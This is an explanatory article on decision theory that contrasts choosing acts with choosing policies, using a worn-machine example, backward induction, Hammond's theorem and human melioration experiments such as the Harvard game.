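# Choosing policies versus choosing acts in sequential decisions

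## What is the difference between choosing an act and choosing a policy?

Decision theory studies how an agent, which may be a person, a firm or a machine, should choose given its beliefs and values. Much of the theory concerns a single choice. Most real choices come in series, however, and an early choice often changes which options come later and how valuable they are. An agent facing a series of choices can evaluate the available acts at each decision and choose the best one, or it can compare whole rules for acting and adopt the best rule.

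An act is a single choice at one decision point. A policy, sometimes called a strategy or a plan, is a rule that specifies what to do, or with what probability to do it, in every situation the agent can distinguish. David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives a small example in its section *Policies*. A person hears a weather forecast, which may be sunny, cloudy or rainy, and then takes an umbrella or leaves it at home. There are two acts but eight policies, because a policy assigns one of the two acts to each of the three forecasts. One such policy is to take the umbrella only if the forecast is rainy. A slightly larger problem in the same section, about whether to check for smoke and whether to call for help, has 1,024 policies.

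Decision theorists usually compare options under uncertainty by their expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. For a policy, the sum includes every course of events that could occur if the agent followed it. The ex ante optimal policy is the one with the highest expected value as judged before the first decision.

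A series of choices can be drawn as a tree. Each choice point has one branch per option, and some branches lead to further choice points, often after the agent has learned something. One-off decisions more often appear as a table, with options in the rows and possible states of the world in the columns. A tree can be turned into a table by giving each policy a row, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes considerable controversy over whether the tree and the table then represent the same problem.

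Three more terms come from the study of artificial agents. The state is everything about the agent and its surroundings that affects later options and payoffs. (Philosophers who follow the statistician Leonard Savage use "state" in nearly the opposite sense, for features of the world outside the agent's control.) A trajectory is the full sequence of states, acts and payoffs in one run. In *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), a program generates a trajectory by drawing an act from the policy, drawing the next state from the dynamics of the environment, and repeating until the run ends. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a payoff once for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a payoff of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1 now. A small factor makes the agent attend mostly to immediate rewards (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026), and a factor of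 0 makes it ignore all later ones. Poole and Mackworth, in the section *Decision Processes*, mention that the factor can also be read as the probability that the agent keeps going for another step.

### A machine that wears out

Suppose an operator runs a machine for ten rounds, starting in good condition. In each round the operator runs it hard or gently, with these results:

| Condition | Run hard | Run gently |
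|---|---|---|
| Good | pays 3, becomes worn | pays 2, stays good |
| Worn | pays 1, stays worn | pays 0, returns to good |

Running the machine hard earns one more than running it gently, in either condition. A myopic operator, who picks the act with the highest immediate payoff and ignores its later effects, therefore runs it hard in every round. This earns 3 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 12. An operator who runs it gently for nine rounds and hard in the last earns 18 plus 3, or 21.

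| Policy | Total over ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Always hard | 12 |
| Hard when good, gentle when worn | 15 |
| Gentle when good, hard when worn | 20 |
| Always gentle | 20 |
| Gentle for nine rounds, then hard | 21 |

Two policies tie at 20 because they produce the same trajectory. They differ only in what they prescribe for a worn machine, and the machine never becomes worn under either. A policy therefore contains instructions for situations that may never arise, and someone who watched all ten rounds could not tell which of the two the operator was following. The best policy scores one point more because it depends on the round number as well as the machine's condition. *Decision Processes* notes more generally that when an agent must stop at a known time, a rule that changes with time can beat every rule that does not.

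A policy that accounts for the future can still choose the more enjoyable act now. In the same section, a character called Sam decides each weekend whether to party or relax. Partying is always more enjoyable in the moment (10 against 7 when healthy, 2 against 0 when sick), but it raises the chance of being sick the following weekend. With a discount factor of 0.8, Sam's best policy is to party when healthy and relax when sick, which is worth 35.71 if Sam starts healthy. The myopic rule is to always party, which is worth about 31.5 from the same start because partying is the wrong choice when Sam is sick.

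### Three things "act-level" can mean

Critics of choosing act by act may mean any of three procedures. The agent might count only the immediate payoff of each act. It might choose each act by its total consequences, given a forecast of its own later choices. Or it might judge one act while holding the rest of its behaviour fixed. Only the first procedure goes wrong in the machine example.

Take the operator who looks ahead and expects to choose well later. In the first round, gentle running pays 2 now and leaves a good machine, which can earn 19 over the nine rounds that remain: 21 in all. Hard running pays 3 now. The best continuation is then to restore the machine at once for no pay and carry on as before, which brings 17, so the total is 20. Gentle running wins by the same margin of one in every round up to the ninth. In the tenth nothing follows, and hard running wins. This operator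 has compared acts and never whole policies, and still ends up with 21. (Working out the figures from the last round backwards is called backward induction.)

Holding the rest of one's behaviour fixed does no harm here either. The standard measure for this comparison in computer science is the Q-value of a policy, which is the expected value of doing one particular act now and following the policy from then on. An operator who always runs the machine hard earns 12. If the operator runs it gently in the first round only, the earnings are 2, then 3 from a machine still in good condition, then 1 in each of the remaining eight rounds, for a total of 13. Switching to gentle running gains one point in the same way in every round but the last, whatever condition the machine is in. Making all those switches produces the policy that earns 21, and changing any single act in that sequence loses a point.

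Holding the rest of one's behaviour fixed is fairly uncontroversial in the machine example, because each round is a separate choice and the payoffs depend only on the machine's condition and the act. It is much more contentious when the agent must use one rule for several choices it cannot tell apart, or when somebody has already acted on a prediction of the choice, as in Newcomb's problem.

Evaluating whole policies does not guarantee that an agent looks far ahead either. Suppose the machine runs for ever and the operator applies a discount factor *d*. Running it gently for ever is worth 2/(1 − *d*), and running it hard for ever is worth 3 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Gentle running is better only if *d* is greater than one half. An operator with a factor of 0.4 could compare every available policy before starting and would still choose to run the machine hard every time, which is worth about 3.67,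 against 3.33 for gentle running. How far ahead an agent looks is separate from whether it evaluates acts or policies, and the ten-round example is evidence only about looking ahead.

### What to suppose, and what to optimise

An agent that looks ahead must also settle what to assume when it evaluates an act. Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by what it causes, holding fixed everything it does not cause. Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by what the agent should expect given that it performs the act, so an outcome that is merely correlated with the act can count for or against it.

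The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* assigns numbers to a story that tobacco companies once promoted, in which a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. If a person is 80% confident of getting cancer given that they smoke and 20% confident given that they do not, then on the book's utilities EDT values smoking at −7 and abstaining at −2, so it recommends abstaining. CDT recommends smoking because it is one unit better whether or not the person gets cancer. The two theories agree about the machine, since hard running is a sign of later wear only because it causes the wear.

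CDT is fundamentally a theory about acts, but its defenders can use it to evaluate other things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a position on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition in advance but irrational to perform the act it later produces. Philosophers have long disputed whether separating these evaluations is sensible or a problem for the theory. The dispute can arise only because evaluating a rule is different from evaluating an act that falls under it.

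Theories of rational choice differ in what they try to optimise. A theory of acts assumes that the agent affects the world only through what it does, and looks for the best act. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, relies on this simplification. A theory of policies allows the agent's rule for choosing acts to affect the world in other ways as well. Suppose a maintenance contractor reads the operator's written instructions before the first round and charges a fee unless they require the operator to restore a worn machine. The two policies that tied at 20 would then have different values, even though the machine would go through identical rounds under both.

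A theory of agents is about which agent it would be best to build, given that the agent is a physical thing whose workings can be read or damaged by other parts of the world. In the example, the controller might sit inside the machine and wear out with it. Each step towards realism makes the mathematics harder. Theories of acts have proofs and widely used algorithms, while theories of policies exist mostly as toy models, and there is no generally accepted formal theory of agents. The distinction between acts and policies does not exactly match the one between CDT and EDT, because there are two ways to extend EDT to a series of decisions, and one evaluates acts while the other evaluates policies.

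Ihor Kendiukhov's *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory* (2026), an essay on the online forum LessWrong, makes a finer division. Kendiukhov calls the uncertain future attached to an option its prospect; in the simplest case, this is a probability distribution over outcomes. A decision theory must specify how to score a prospect, which prospect belongs to each candidate act or policy, and how choices at different times should fit together. A prospect can be scored by its expected value or by another rule, such as one that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. CDT and EDT differ in which prospect they assign to a candidate, so they can recommend different acts even given the same causal facts and the same scoring rule.

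The literature gives at least four answers to the question of how choices fit together over time. A naive agent plans without foreseeing its own changes of mind. A sophisticated agent foresees them and plans around them, while a resolute agent keeps to the original plan despite them. An updateless agent follows the policy that was best before any observation, even after learning which case is actual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also calls the naive approach "myopic", which can cause confusion because the naive planner's failing is different from the myopic operator's. A naive planner may look very far ahead and be wrong only about what it will later want.

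Kendiukhov also warns that writing an agent's options as plans is only notation. It does not imply that the agent has committed to anything, or that its plan existed before the world responded to it. So relabelling acts as one-line policies does not help settle the dispute over whether to evaluate acts or policies.

The essay's main thesis is that the three answers constrain one another. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes and rescores its options whenever news arrives can come to reject the plan it preferred at the start. The scoring rule doesn't have this effect if the agent carries out its original plan. On this view, whether a scoring rule is coherent depends on what it is combined with, so it makes little sense to judge the rule on its own. The thesis is plausible for the cases Kendiukhov works through, each of which depends on stated assumptions about the agent and the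 problems it faces.

Kendiukhov does not treat an agent's horizon as a separate question. It fits most naturally under scoring, because a discount factor is part of how an agent turns a trajectory into a number. The myopic operator who ends up with 12 therefore has a scoring problem, since payoffs after the current round get no weight. Switching from CDT to EDT would not help, nor would committing to a plan chosen with the same scoring.

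## When does choosing act by act produce the best policy?

An operator who compared only acts, working back from the last round, found the best policy for the ten-round machine. The method works for a large class of problems because of what the mathematician Richard Bellman called the principle of optimality: from any point an optimal policy can reach, the rest of the policy is optimal for the remaining problem. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, compare this to planning a drive. If the best route from Seattle to Los Angeles passes through San Francisco, its last part must be the best route from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Otherwise the driver could improve the whole trip by replacing that part with a better one.

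Backward induction uses the principle to build a policy from the end. Write *V*ₙ(*s*) for the most that an agent can expect to earn from state *s* with *n* rounds left, and *Q*ₙ(*s*, *a*) for the most it can expect if it begins with act *a*. With no rounds left the value is zero. Otherwise:

*Q*ₙ(*s*, *a*) = immediate payoff of *a* in *s* + expected value of *V*ₙ₋₁(next state)

*V*ₙ(*s*) = the highest *Q*ₙ(*s*, *a*) among the available acts

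These are the Bellman equations. For the machine they give the following act values:

| Rounds left | Good: gentle | Good: hard | Worn: gentle | Worn: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 21 | 20 | 19 | 18 |

Gentle running stays better by 1 in every round before the last because the operator can earn 2 more afterwards from a good machine than from a worn one, while running it hard earns only 1 extra. There are 20 combinations of round and condition, with two acts for each, so choosing act by act requires only 40 act values for all ten rounds. Comparing whole policies would mean checking about a million.

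Taking the highest-valued act in every state is an optimal policy, by induction on the number of rounds left. It is optimal with one round left. Suppose it is optimal with *n* − 1 rounds left. Any policy for *n* rounds begins with some act *a* and continues from whichever state follows. The continuation is worth at most *V*ₙ₋₁ in that state, so the whole policy is worth at most *Q*ₙ(*s*, *a*), which is at most *V*ₙ(*s*). An agent that takes the highest-valued act now and in every later state earns exactly *V*ₙ(*s*), so its policy is optimal with *n* rounds left.

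Hardt and Recht stress the step in the derivation where the agent picks the best continuation separately for each state that might come up and only then takes the average. This step requires a policy that can respond to what the agent observes, so backward induction assumes that the agent sees the state before choosing. For example, someone who wins 1 for correctly naming the face of a tossed coin can expect 1 if they see the coin first, but only 0.5 if they must name it beforehand.

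The converse does not quite hold, because an ex ante optimal policy can still prescribe bad acts in states it never reaches, such as the worn-machine state under the policy that earns 21.

### The machine with no last round

If the machine runs for ever, the problem that remains after each round is the original problem again. The Bellman equations then have the same unknowns on both sides. With discount factor *d*, and with *G* and *W* for the values of a good and a worn machine, they are:

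*G* = the larger of 2 + *dG* (gentle) and 3 + *dW* (hard)

*W* = the larger of *dG* (gentle) and 1 + *dW* (hard)

Gentle running is better for both good and worn machines when *d*(*G* − *W*) is greater than 1. If the operator always runs the machine gently, *G* is 2 + *dG* and *W* is *dG*, so *G* − *W* is 2. If the operator always runs it hard, *G* is 3 + *dW* and *W* is 1 + *dW*, so *G* − *W* is again 2. Gentle running is therefore best exactly when *d* is greater than one half. When *d* is one half, every policy is worth 4 starting from a good machine.

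The earlier comparison between always gentle and always hard gave the same threshold, but it covered only two policies. The Bellman equations show that no other policy does better, even one that alternates or depends on the machine's whole history. Myopic choice is the case *d* = 0, where *G* and *W* equal the immediate payoffs of 3 and 1.

An operator could instead maximise the average payoff per round, which is 2 for always gentle and 1 for always hard. Hardt and Recht warn that average-payoff problems are hard to solve with the standard methods except in special cases, and they describe discounting as a mathematical convenience. An artificial agent's discount factor therefore does not always reflect a considered judgement about how much the future matters.

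In some problems, looking ahead changes nothing. *The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) models a market with two learning agents. A market maker sets how strongly each trade moves the price, and a market taker chooses how much to buy or sell. Each agent's wealth is its cash plus its inventory valued at the current price. A myopic agent maximises its expected gain over the next round, which equals its inventory multiplied by the expected change in price. Both agents hold inventory, so both do better when purchases raise the price a lot and sales lower it only a little. Under certain conditions, a simple learning rule leads them to persistent overpricing, in which the price drifts ever further above the path that outside shocks alone would produce.

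The far-sighted agents in the model maximise the long-run average growth of the logarithm of their wealth. Where that growth is positive, it also rises when purchases move the price more and sales move it less, so these agents have reason to adopt the same strategies. But the two objectives rank some strategies differently. If purchases and sales are equally likely, and a purchase raises the price by 50% while a sale lowers it by 40%, the expected price rises by 5% per trade. Yet one purchase and one sale together leave the price 10% lower.

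The machine is different because running it hard now reduces what it can earn later, whereas pushing up the price in this model does not make the next push harder. Foscari and colleagues present the model as a proof of concept that leaves out countervailing forces. The shared incentive also disappears when total inventory is zero, as in prediction markets, where every bet on an outcome has a matching bet against it.

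### Conditions for agreement

Backward induction finds an ex ante optimal policy for any finite problem in which six conditions hold.

| Condition | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The agent's utility function stays the same | The agent later ranks outcomes differently and abandons its plan, as with present-biased discounting |
| It ranks prospects by expected utility | Its choice on one branch can depend on what the other branches offered, as with risk-weighted utility |
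| It updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule | It arrives at a decision with different probabilities from those behind the plan |
| It remembers any past facts that still matter | It cannot tell some situations apart, so it cannot give each its own act |
| Chances depend on its acts and not on its plan | An act can be best in its own situation and still belong to a worse policy |
| It can combine later choices freely | The best act in one situation may rule out the best act in another |

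The expected-utility condition is the least obvious. Suppose an agent scores a gamble by its average payoff minus half its standard deviation. A coin toss settles whether it receives 10 or faces a choice between a certain 3 and a second coin toss for 10 or nothing. Before the first toss, the plan to take the certain 3 scores 4.75 and the plan to gamble scores about 5.33, so the agent plans to gamble. If it then reaches the choice, the certain 3 scores 3 and the gamble only 2.5, so it takes the 3, even though nothing surprising has happened and its tastes have not changed. The gamble scored better beforehand because of the possible 10 on the other branch, which is no longer available.

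Under Bayes's rule, an agent that learns something adopts its old probabilities conditional on what it has learned. The value of a plan is then the average of the values the agent will assign after each possible observation. An operator who departs from the rule might plan to stop a machine if a warning light shows, because the light would mean a 60% chance of a fault, but then see the light, believe the chance is 20%, and keep the machine running. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Brian Skyrms that, in some specially built series of choices, a planner who departs from the rule will pick a strategy that is certain to do worse than another available one.

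The operator can meet the memory requirement even after forgetting all the earlier rounds, because the machine's current condition and the round number contain everything relevant.

Choosing act by act can miss the best policy when chances depend on the plan, as they do with the contractor who reads the operator's instructions. Suppose the fee is 2 unless the instructions require the operator to restore a worn machine in every round. Backward induction recommends running a worn machine hard in round ten, since no later round would benefit from the repair. An operator who puts this in the instructions pays the fee and ends with 19. An operator who promises to restore a worn machine even in round ten ends with 21 and never has to keep the promise.

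The last condition fails when one limit covers several branches. Suppose a regulator caps a firm's overall chance of an accident at 5%, counting both what the firm would do in a wet year and what it would do in a dry one. The risk the firm is allowed to take in a dry year then depends on what it would have done in a wet one, even though only one of them will happen.

### Hammond's theorem

That list assumes expected utility. The economist Peter Hammond instead argued from consistent behaviour across decision trees to expected utility. *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (Hammond 1992) sets out his premises. A rule of behaviour must cover every logically possible finite tree. It must recommend the same acts in a subtree whether the subtree stands alone or forms part of a larger tree. Only consequences may matter, so two trees that offer the same probability distributions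 over consequences must lead to the same choice among those distributions.

Hammond proves that such behaviour reveals a complete and transitive ranking of prospects that satisfies the independence axiom. Under this axiom, if one prospect is better than another, it stays better when an agent mixes each with the same third prospect in the same proportions. Adding the premise of continuity yields expected utility. Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. This excludes agents for whom no chance of a gain, however high, could justify any risk of a particular loss.

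The two-coin example contains the core of the proof. When the agent faces the choice in isolation, it takes the certain 3. The subtree premise requires it to take the 3 after the first toss as well. The consequences premise then requires it to prefer the plan containing the 3 when offered the two complete plans as a single choice. But the agent scores the other plan higher, so it cannot satisfy all the premises.

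Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, rebuilds the argument around regret, using an example from Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, because a total of $2,228.41 seems hardly different. He then realises that if he already owned the car, he would not pay $93.85 for a radio. An agent can avoid foreseeable mistakes of this kind in every finite decision tree only if its preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and the sure-thing principle, which is the counterpart of independence for events without known probabilities.

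Critics have mostly attacked the premise that an agent judges a subproblem inside a larger tree as it would on its own. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond, 2026) treats each decision as the start of a fresh tree in which earlier plans have no role, so "by construction" plan and behaviour cannot conflict. Mark Machina and Edward McClennen, who defend preferences that violate independence, reject this way of choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes a narrower objection from Teddy Seidenfeld. Agents without a complete and transitive ranking can pass his own test of consistency over time, but those who violate only independence cannot.

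The theorem is a weak objection to someone who scores whole plans by average and spread and then carries out the winning plan, because that person openly rejects the subtree premise. It is a much stronger objection to someone who wants to keep the scoring rule and also judge each decision afresh. In the two-coin example, doing both means following a plan worth 4.75 instead of one worth 5.33.

### Which goals can an agent pursue as a sum of rewards?

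The Bellman equations above add up a payoff for each step. An agent can maximize expected utility without having goals of this form, since it could assign a separate utility to every complete trajectory. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, identify the extra assumptions this form requires.

A weaker assumption is memorylessness, which means that the path an agent took to a state makes no difference to how it compares possible futures from there. Together with the axioms of expected utility, this gives each step a reward *r* and a positive multiplier *m*, and the utility of a trajectory is *r* + *m* × (the utility of the rest). An ordinary discount factor is the special case in which *m* is the same number below 1 at every step. When multipliers differ between steps, an act with a higher reward and a better continuation can still give a lower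 total utility. For example, an act with a reward of 1, a multiplier of 0.1 and a continuation worth 10 gives 2, while an act with a reward of 0, a multiplier of 1 and a continuation worth 9 gives 9.

Additivity, their stronger assumption, rules out such cases. It sets every multiplier to 1, so utility is a sum of rewards, and a better beginning joined to a better ending always makes a better whole. Under memorylessness alone, some optimal policy still depends only on the current state, provided that long-run utilities converge. An agent can use the Bellman equations with *m* multiplying the value of the next state.

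Some reasonable preferences fail even memorylessness. Suppose a traveller can reach a town by the coast road or the mountain road and can return by either. The traveller wants to see both, and so prefers to return by the road not taken on the way there. If the state records only that the traveller is in the town, no rewards and positive multipliers can express this preference, because the coast road home would have to rank both above and below the mountain road.

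Putting more of the past into the state solves this problem, here by recording which road the traveller took. This works in general for finite trajectories, but the number of states can double with every two-way choice the agent must record. The result of Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh therefore qualifies the reward hypothesis, a well-known claim in reinforcement learning that maximising a sum of rewards captures everything we mean by goals. It is easy to make one chosen policy optimal by giving a reward of 1 for each act that matches it and −1 for each act that doesn't, but those rewards will not show how much better one imperfect policy is than another.

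### When the tree is too large to solve

The philosopher John Pollock raises a different kind of objection in *Against Optimality*. He first argues that agents cannot choose acts singly because acts interact. Suppose someone must move a ton of gold and a ton of silver in a one-ton truck. Taking both at once may be the best single trip, even though it risks breaking the springs, but two separate trips would be better. The example shows a problem with evaluating each trip in isolation. Backward induction avoids this problem because it evaluates the gold trip together with the best continuation, which is to go back for the silver.

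Pollock has a more basic objection to choosing plans. Real agents make local plans, which cover a few goals and leave the rest open, and a planner can nearly always extend a local plan. Suppose a robot must deliver a document to one of two offices. Delivery to the first is worth 5, delivery to the second is worth 4, and recharging the battery, an unrelated task, is worth 3. Using the second office and then recharging is worth 7, which beats simply using the first office. Using the first office and then recharging is worth 8, but adding another task to the second-office plan could put that plan ahead again. If the robot adopts a plan only when no competing plan has a higher expected value, it may never adopt one.

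Universal plans, which cover everything the agent will ever do, avoid this problem because nobody can extend them. But an agent that tracks just 300 yes-or-no facts can face 2^300 situations, or about 10^90. Pollock argues that people who favour Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model behind the Bellman equations, have the same two options. They can model the whole world, which he considers hopeless, or only a small part of it, in which case the best policy they find may not belong to the best policy for a larger part.

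Pollock proposes that an agent merge all the plans it has adopted into a master plan, and judge a new plan by whether adding it raises the master plan's expected value. This works well for the robot, because it counts the value of recharging once, whichever office the robot chooses, and choosing the first office then gives an expected value higher by 1.

Choosing a policy can be easier than the size of the state space suggests, as one of Pollock's own examples shows. A player has 300 turns to press buttons that can remove 300 numbered blocks from a table. Each press costs $2, each removed block pays $100, and the player may pay $1 to look at the table between turns. Half the blocks are likely to be greasy, and a press removes a greasy block only 10% of the time. A complete policy would cover more than 10^744 states of knowledge. But people see at once that they should press each button once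 and never look, which earns $15,900 on average. They need to consider only the states that their own plan could reach.

Most problems have no such shortcut, and an agent has to stop its analysis somewhere. Hammond represents this as a truncated tree, with whole branches cut off. Backward induction then has no consequences to start from at the cuts. An earlier version of the paper, Hammond (2025), fills each gap with an estimate of what the missing subtree would be worth if the agent could analyse it fully, so the agent can work backwards as before. Chess programs use such estimates for positions they cannot play out to the end.

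Such an agent follows a procedure instead of a fixed policy. After each decision it drops the branches it can no longer reach, uses the saved effort to model the rest in more detail, and decides again. The new model may contain possibilities that the old one left out. A village that considers only the costs and benefits of deepening its well may later discover that the extra water would come from under its neighbours, and then have to decide whether to pay for a survey. Hammond uses the term "enlivened" for a decision tree that grows in ways the agent could not have listed beforehand.

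How good the decisions are now depends on the estimates, though the estimates need not be very accurate. Suppose an operator of the ten-round machine analyses only the current round and guesses how much more a good machine will be worth afterwards than a worn one. In every round but the last, the true difference is 2, and an operator who guesses anything above 1 will run the machine gently. An operator who always guesses zero acts like the myopic operator and earns 12.

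## How do past choices change the agent that makes the next one?

In the ten-round example, the machine wears out but its operator stays the same. In many other series of choices, the agent changes too. Eating a food dulls the appetite for it, exercise gets easier with practice, and regular drinking builds up tolerance. These changes are part of the agent's state, so a person who knew how their tastes would shift could still plan by backward induction, but people often choose as if their tastes were fixed.

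The psychologist Richard Herrnstein and his collaborators studied a pattern they called melioration, in which an agent shifts towards the option that is currently more rewarding and ignores how choosing it lowers later rewards. *Utility Maximization and Melioration* (Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1993) illustrates this with a person who lives on free caviar and hamburger. Hamburger always tastes the same, while caviar is much better at first but becomes less enjoyable with repetition. Suppose hamburger is always worth 4 and caviar is worth 10 − 10*c*, where *c* is the share of recent meals that were caviar. The two foods are equally good when *c* is 60%. A meliorating eater settles there and averages 4 a meal, the same as someone who never eats caviar. The best share is 30%, at which caviar is worth 7 and the average meal is worth 4.9.

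Herrnstein and colleagues use the term "internality" for an effect of a person's behaviour on themselves that they ignore or give too little weight. The term adapts the economist's "externality", a harm or benefit to other people that the chooser doesn't take into account. An internality can make a bad habit reinforce itself. Someone who works too many evenings damages their home life, which makes evenings at home less pleasant and work more attractive by comparison.

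The caviar case also has a two-period version, in which the eater pays for the food out of a fixed budget. The eater chooses amounts of caviar (*C*) and hamburger (*H*) in each period to maximise

*U*₁(*C*₁, *H*₁) + *U*₂(*C*₂, *H*₂, *C*₁)

First-period caviar appears in both terms because it changes how much the eater enjoys the food in period two. If caviar costs *p* and hamburger costs *q*, the first-period diet satisfies this first-order condition:

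(∂*U*₁/∂*C*₁ + *μ* × ∂*U*₂/∂*C*₁) / *p* = (∂*U*₁/∂*H*₁) / *q*

Here ∂*U*₁/∂*C*₁ is the extra enjoyment that a little more caviar gives at once, and ∂*U*₂/∂*C*₁ is its effect on later enjoyment, which is negative. The weight *μ* is 1 for an eater who maximises fully and 0 for a pure meliorator. In the numerical example, the share of caviar is 60% divided by 1 + *μ*. An eater with a weight of one half has caviar at 40% of meals and averages 4.8, so giving later effects half their proper weight recovers most of the loss.

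The weight describes behaviour but doesn't explain it. It may be low because the eater hasn't noticed that caviar gets less enjoyable the more often they eat it, or has noticed but can't work out what that implies for their choices, or understands all this but can't resist. So a meliorator may care a great deal about the future. Someone who values every later meal but plans as if recent meals had no effect on taste will make the same choices as someone who cares only about tonight, because they have left recent meals out of the state.

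### Experiments with coin machines

Much of the early evidence came from rats and pigeons. In a typical experiment, one option gives a reward after a varying number of responses. The other has a reward ready after a varying interval, no matter how little the animal uses it. The best policy is to work mostly at the first option and check the second occasionally. The animals check the second too often, and Herrnstein and colleagues estimated that they lose between a quarter and a third of the available rewards as a result.

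Herrnstein and other co-workers gave 17 people a similar problem in 1986. The players had ten minutes to earn as much as they could by pressing either of two keys. Each press earned two cents and was followed by a wait. The wait after key 1 was always two seconds shorter than the wait after key 2, but both waits grew as key 1's share of the last ten choices rose. Apart from the last few presses, the best policy was to use key 2 every time, but nobody did. All but one pressed key 1 more often than key 2, and more than 40% pressed it at least nine times in ten. Pressing key 1 every time, as pure melioration requires, earned 67% of the maximum.

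The 1993 experiments used a "money machine" on a computer screen. Players pressed a left or right arrow, and a coin dropped from the matching hopper. The coin's value, or the time it took to fall, depended on the player's recent choices. In the first experiment, with 64 people, the best policy was to press the right-hand key about 86% of the time, while melioration predicted about 20%. Players averaged between 70% and 80% when the payoffs depended on their last six choices, and between 60% and 70% when they depended on the last 20. These averages were closer to the best policy than to melioration's prediction, and players improved with practice.

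A second experiment, with 16 people, imitated the caviar problem. The more often a player chose one coin, the less it was worth, while the other coin slowly gained value. People did worse in this experiment. In their first session, players whose payoffs depended on their last six choices ended up about halfway between the best allocation and the meliorating one. Those whose payoffs depended on their last 20 choices ended up almost three-quarters of the way to the meliorating one.

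The contrast is sharpest in versions where a pure meliorator would always use one key and a maximiser would use it only at the very end.

| What the player's choices affected | Choices of the meliorating key |
|---|---|
| Value of the coins, last 10 choices count | 31% |
| Time the coins took to fall, last 10 choices count | 78% |
| Time, when earning coins, last 3 choices count | 46% |
| Time, when earning coins, last 10 choices count | 85% |
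| Time, no hint | 86% |
| Time, vague hint | 73% |
| Time, explicit hint | 40% |

Herrnstein and colleagues explain the gap between the first two rows mainly by noting that players could read a coin's value off the screen but had to estimate a delay. They also suggest that waiting is unpleasant immediately, whereas players can't use the money until the session ends.

To test for impatience, the researchers ran a version in which players lost every coin that fell, so they wanted the coins to fall slowly. Choosing the quicker coin each time slowed the whole series, so an impatient player would do well by accident. Players did slightly better when losing coins than when earning them, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.06). Impatience may explain some of the melioration, but probably not most of it.

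The hints only partly worked. The explicit hint was that repeatedly choosing one dispenser would speed up both, and repeatedly choosing the other would slow both down. Of the 12 people who read it, three came close to maximising and two still meliorated. People who went against the hint either gave no clear reason or said they doubted it, in some cases because their own results seemed to contradict it. People given the vague hint chose the meliorating key 58% of the time in the first two-thirds of the session and 73% in the last third, so their choices got worse with experience. Several people in the hint groups could state a reasonable rule afterwards despite having played badly, so it is unclear when they worked it out.

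### The Harvard game

Later researchers turned the same structure into the Harvard game, in which choices change the chance of a fixed reward. In *Melioration as Rational Choice* (2013), Sims, Neth and colleagues used a version with two buttons, 800 presses and a reward of two cents. The players did not know which button was which.

| Maximising presses among the last ten | Chance of reward, maximising button | Chance of reward, meliorating button |
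|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 33% |
| 5 | 33% | 67% |
| 10 | 67% | 100% |

At every moment, the meliorating button offers a chance of reward that is higher by 1/3. But Neth, Sims and Gray (2006) calculate in *Melioration Dominates Maximization* that each meliorating press lowers the chance of reward by 1/15 on each of the next ten presses, a total loss of 2/3, or twice the immediate gain. Over the 800 presses, always maximising earns $10.67 on average, and always meliorating earns $5.33. Meliorating gains more than it loses only in the last five presses, when few later presses remain to be affected.

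An informed player would meliorate only if they discounted later payoffs by more than about 13% per press, because otherwise the later losses outweigh the immediate gain. That would be extreme impatience, since presses came every three or four seconds and players collected their money at the end in any case.

Even so, most people meliorate. Sims and colleagues tested 12 students, who pressed the maximising button 46% of the time and earned $7.72 on average. Seven clearly favoured meliorating and three clearly favoured maximising.

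Tunney and Shanks (2002), in *A Re-examination of Melioration and Rational Choice*, found that people maximised when their choices changed the size of the payoff and meliorated when their choices changed its probability. A player can see the size of a payoff after one press but needs many presses to estimate its probability. Practice without rewards overcame the problem in the probability version.

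Forecasts did not reliably lead players to maximise. Every ten presses, Neth and colleagues showed some players what they could expect to win by carrying on as before and what they could win by maximising. Players maximised on 55% of presses when the forecast covered the rest of the session, 46% when it covered the next 20 presses, and 38% when they had no forecast. With only ten people in each group, these differences were not statistically significant. At least half of every group still favoured meliorating, though the few players who discovered maximising rarely switched back.

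Sims and colleagues also review experiments that made the player's situation easier to see. For example, when Todd Gureckis and Bradley Love added cues about the game's current state, players maximised more. Players also do better when the game depends on a shorter stretch of their history, as they did with the coin machines.

Stillwell and Tunney (2012), in *Individuals' insight into intrapersonal externalities*, separated the immediate and delayed effects of pressing a button. The short-term button always earned 10 points and the long-term button always earned 5. Each press also used between one and three units of a session's allowance of 150, and used more when more of the last ten presses had been short-term. Always pressing the long-term button earned 750 points in a session, against 530 for the short-term button. The 49 participants increasingly used the long-term button over eight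 sessions, whether they received a fixed fee or payment by results. The successful ones had learned that the short-term button generally increased the units used by the next press and the long-term button reduced them. They succeeded without knowing that the last ten presses determined the number of units.

### The case for melioration as rational learning

Anyone who keeps a simple tally in the Harvard game will conclude that the meliorating button is better. If a player presses the two buttons equally often at random, the meliorating one pays about 67% of the time and the maximising one about 33%. The player can see the advantage of maximising only by comparing a long run of one button with a long run of the other. Otto and Love (2010), in *You don't want to know what you're missing*, found that showing people what the other option would have paid severely hindered their long-run choices.

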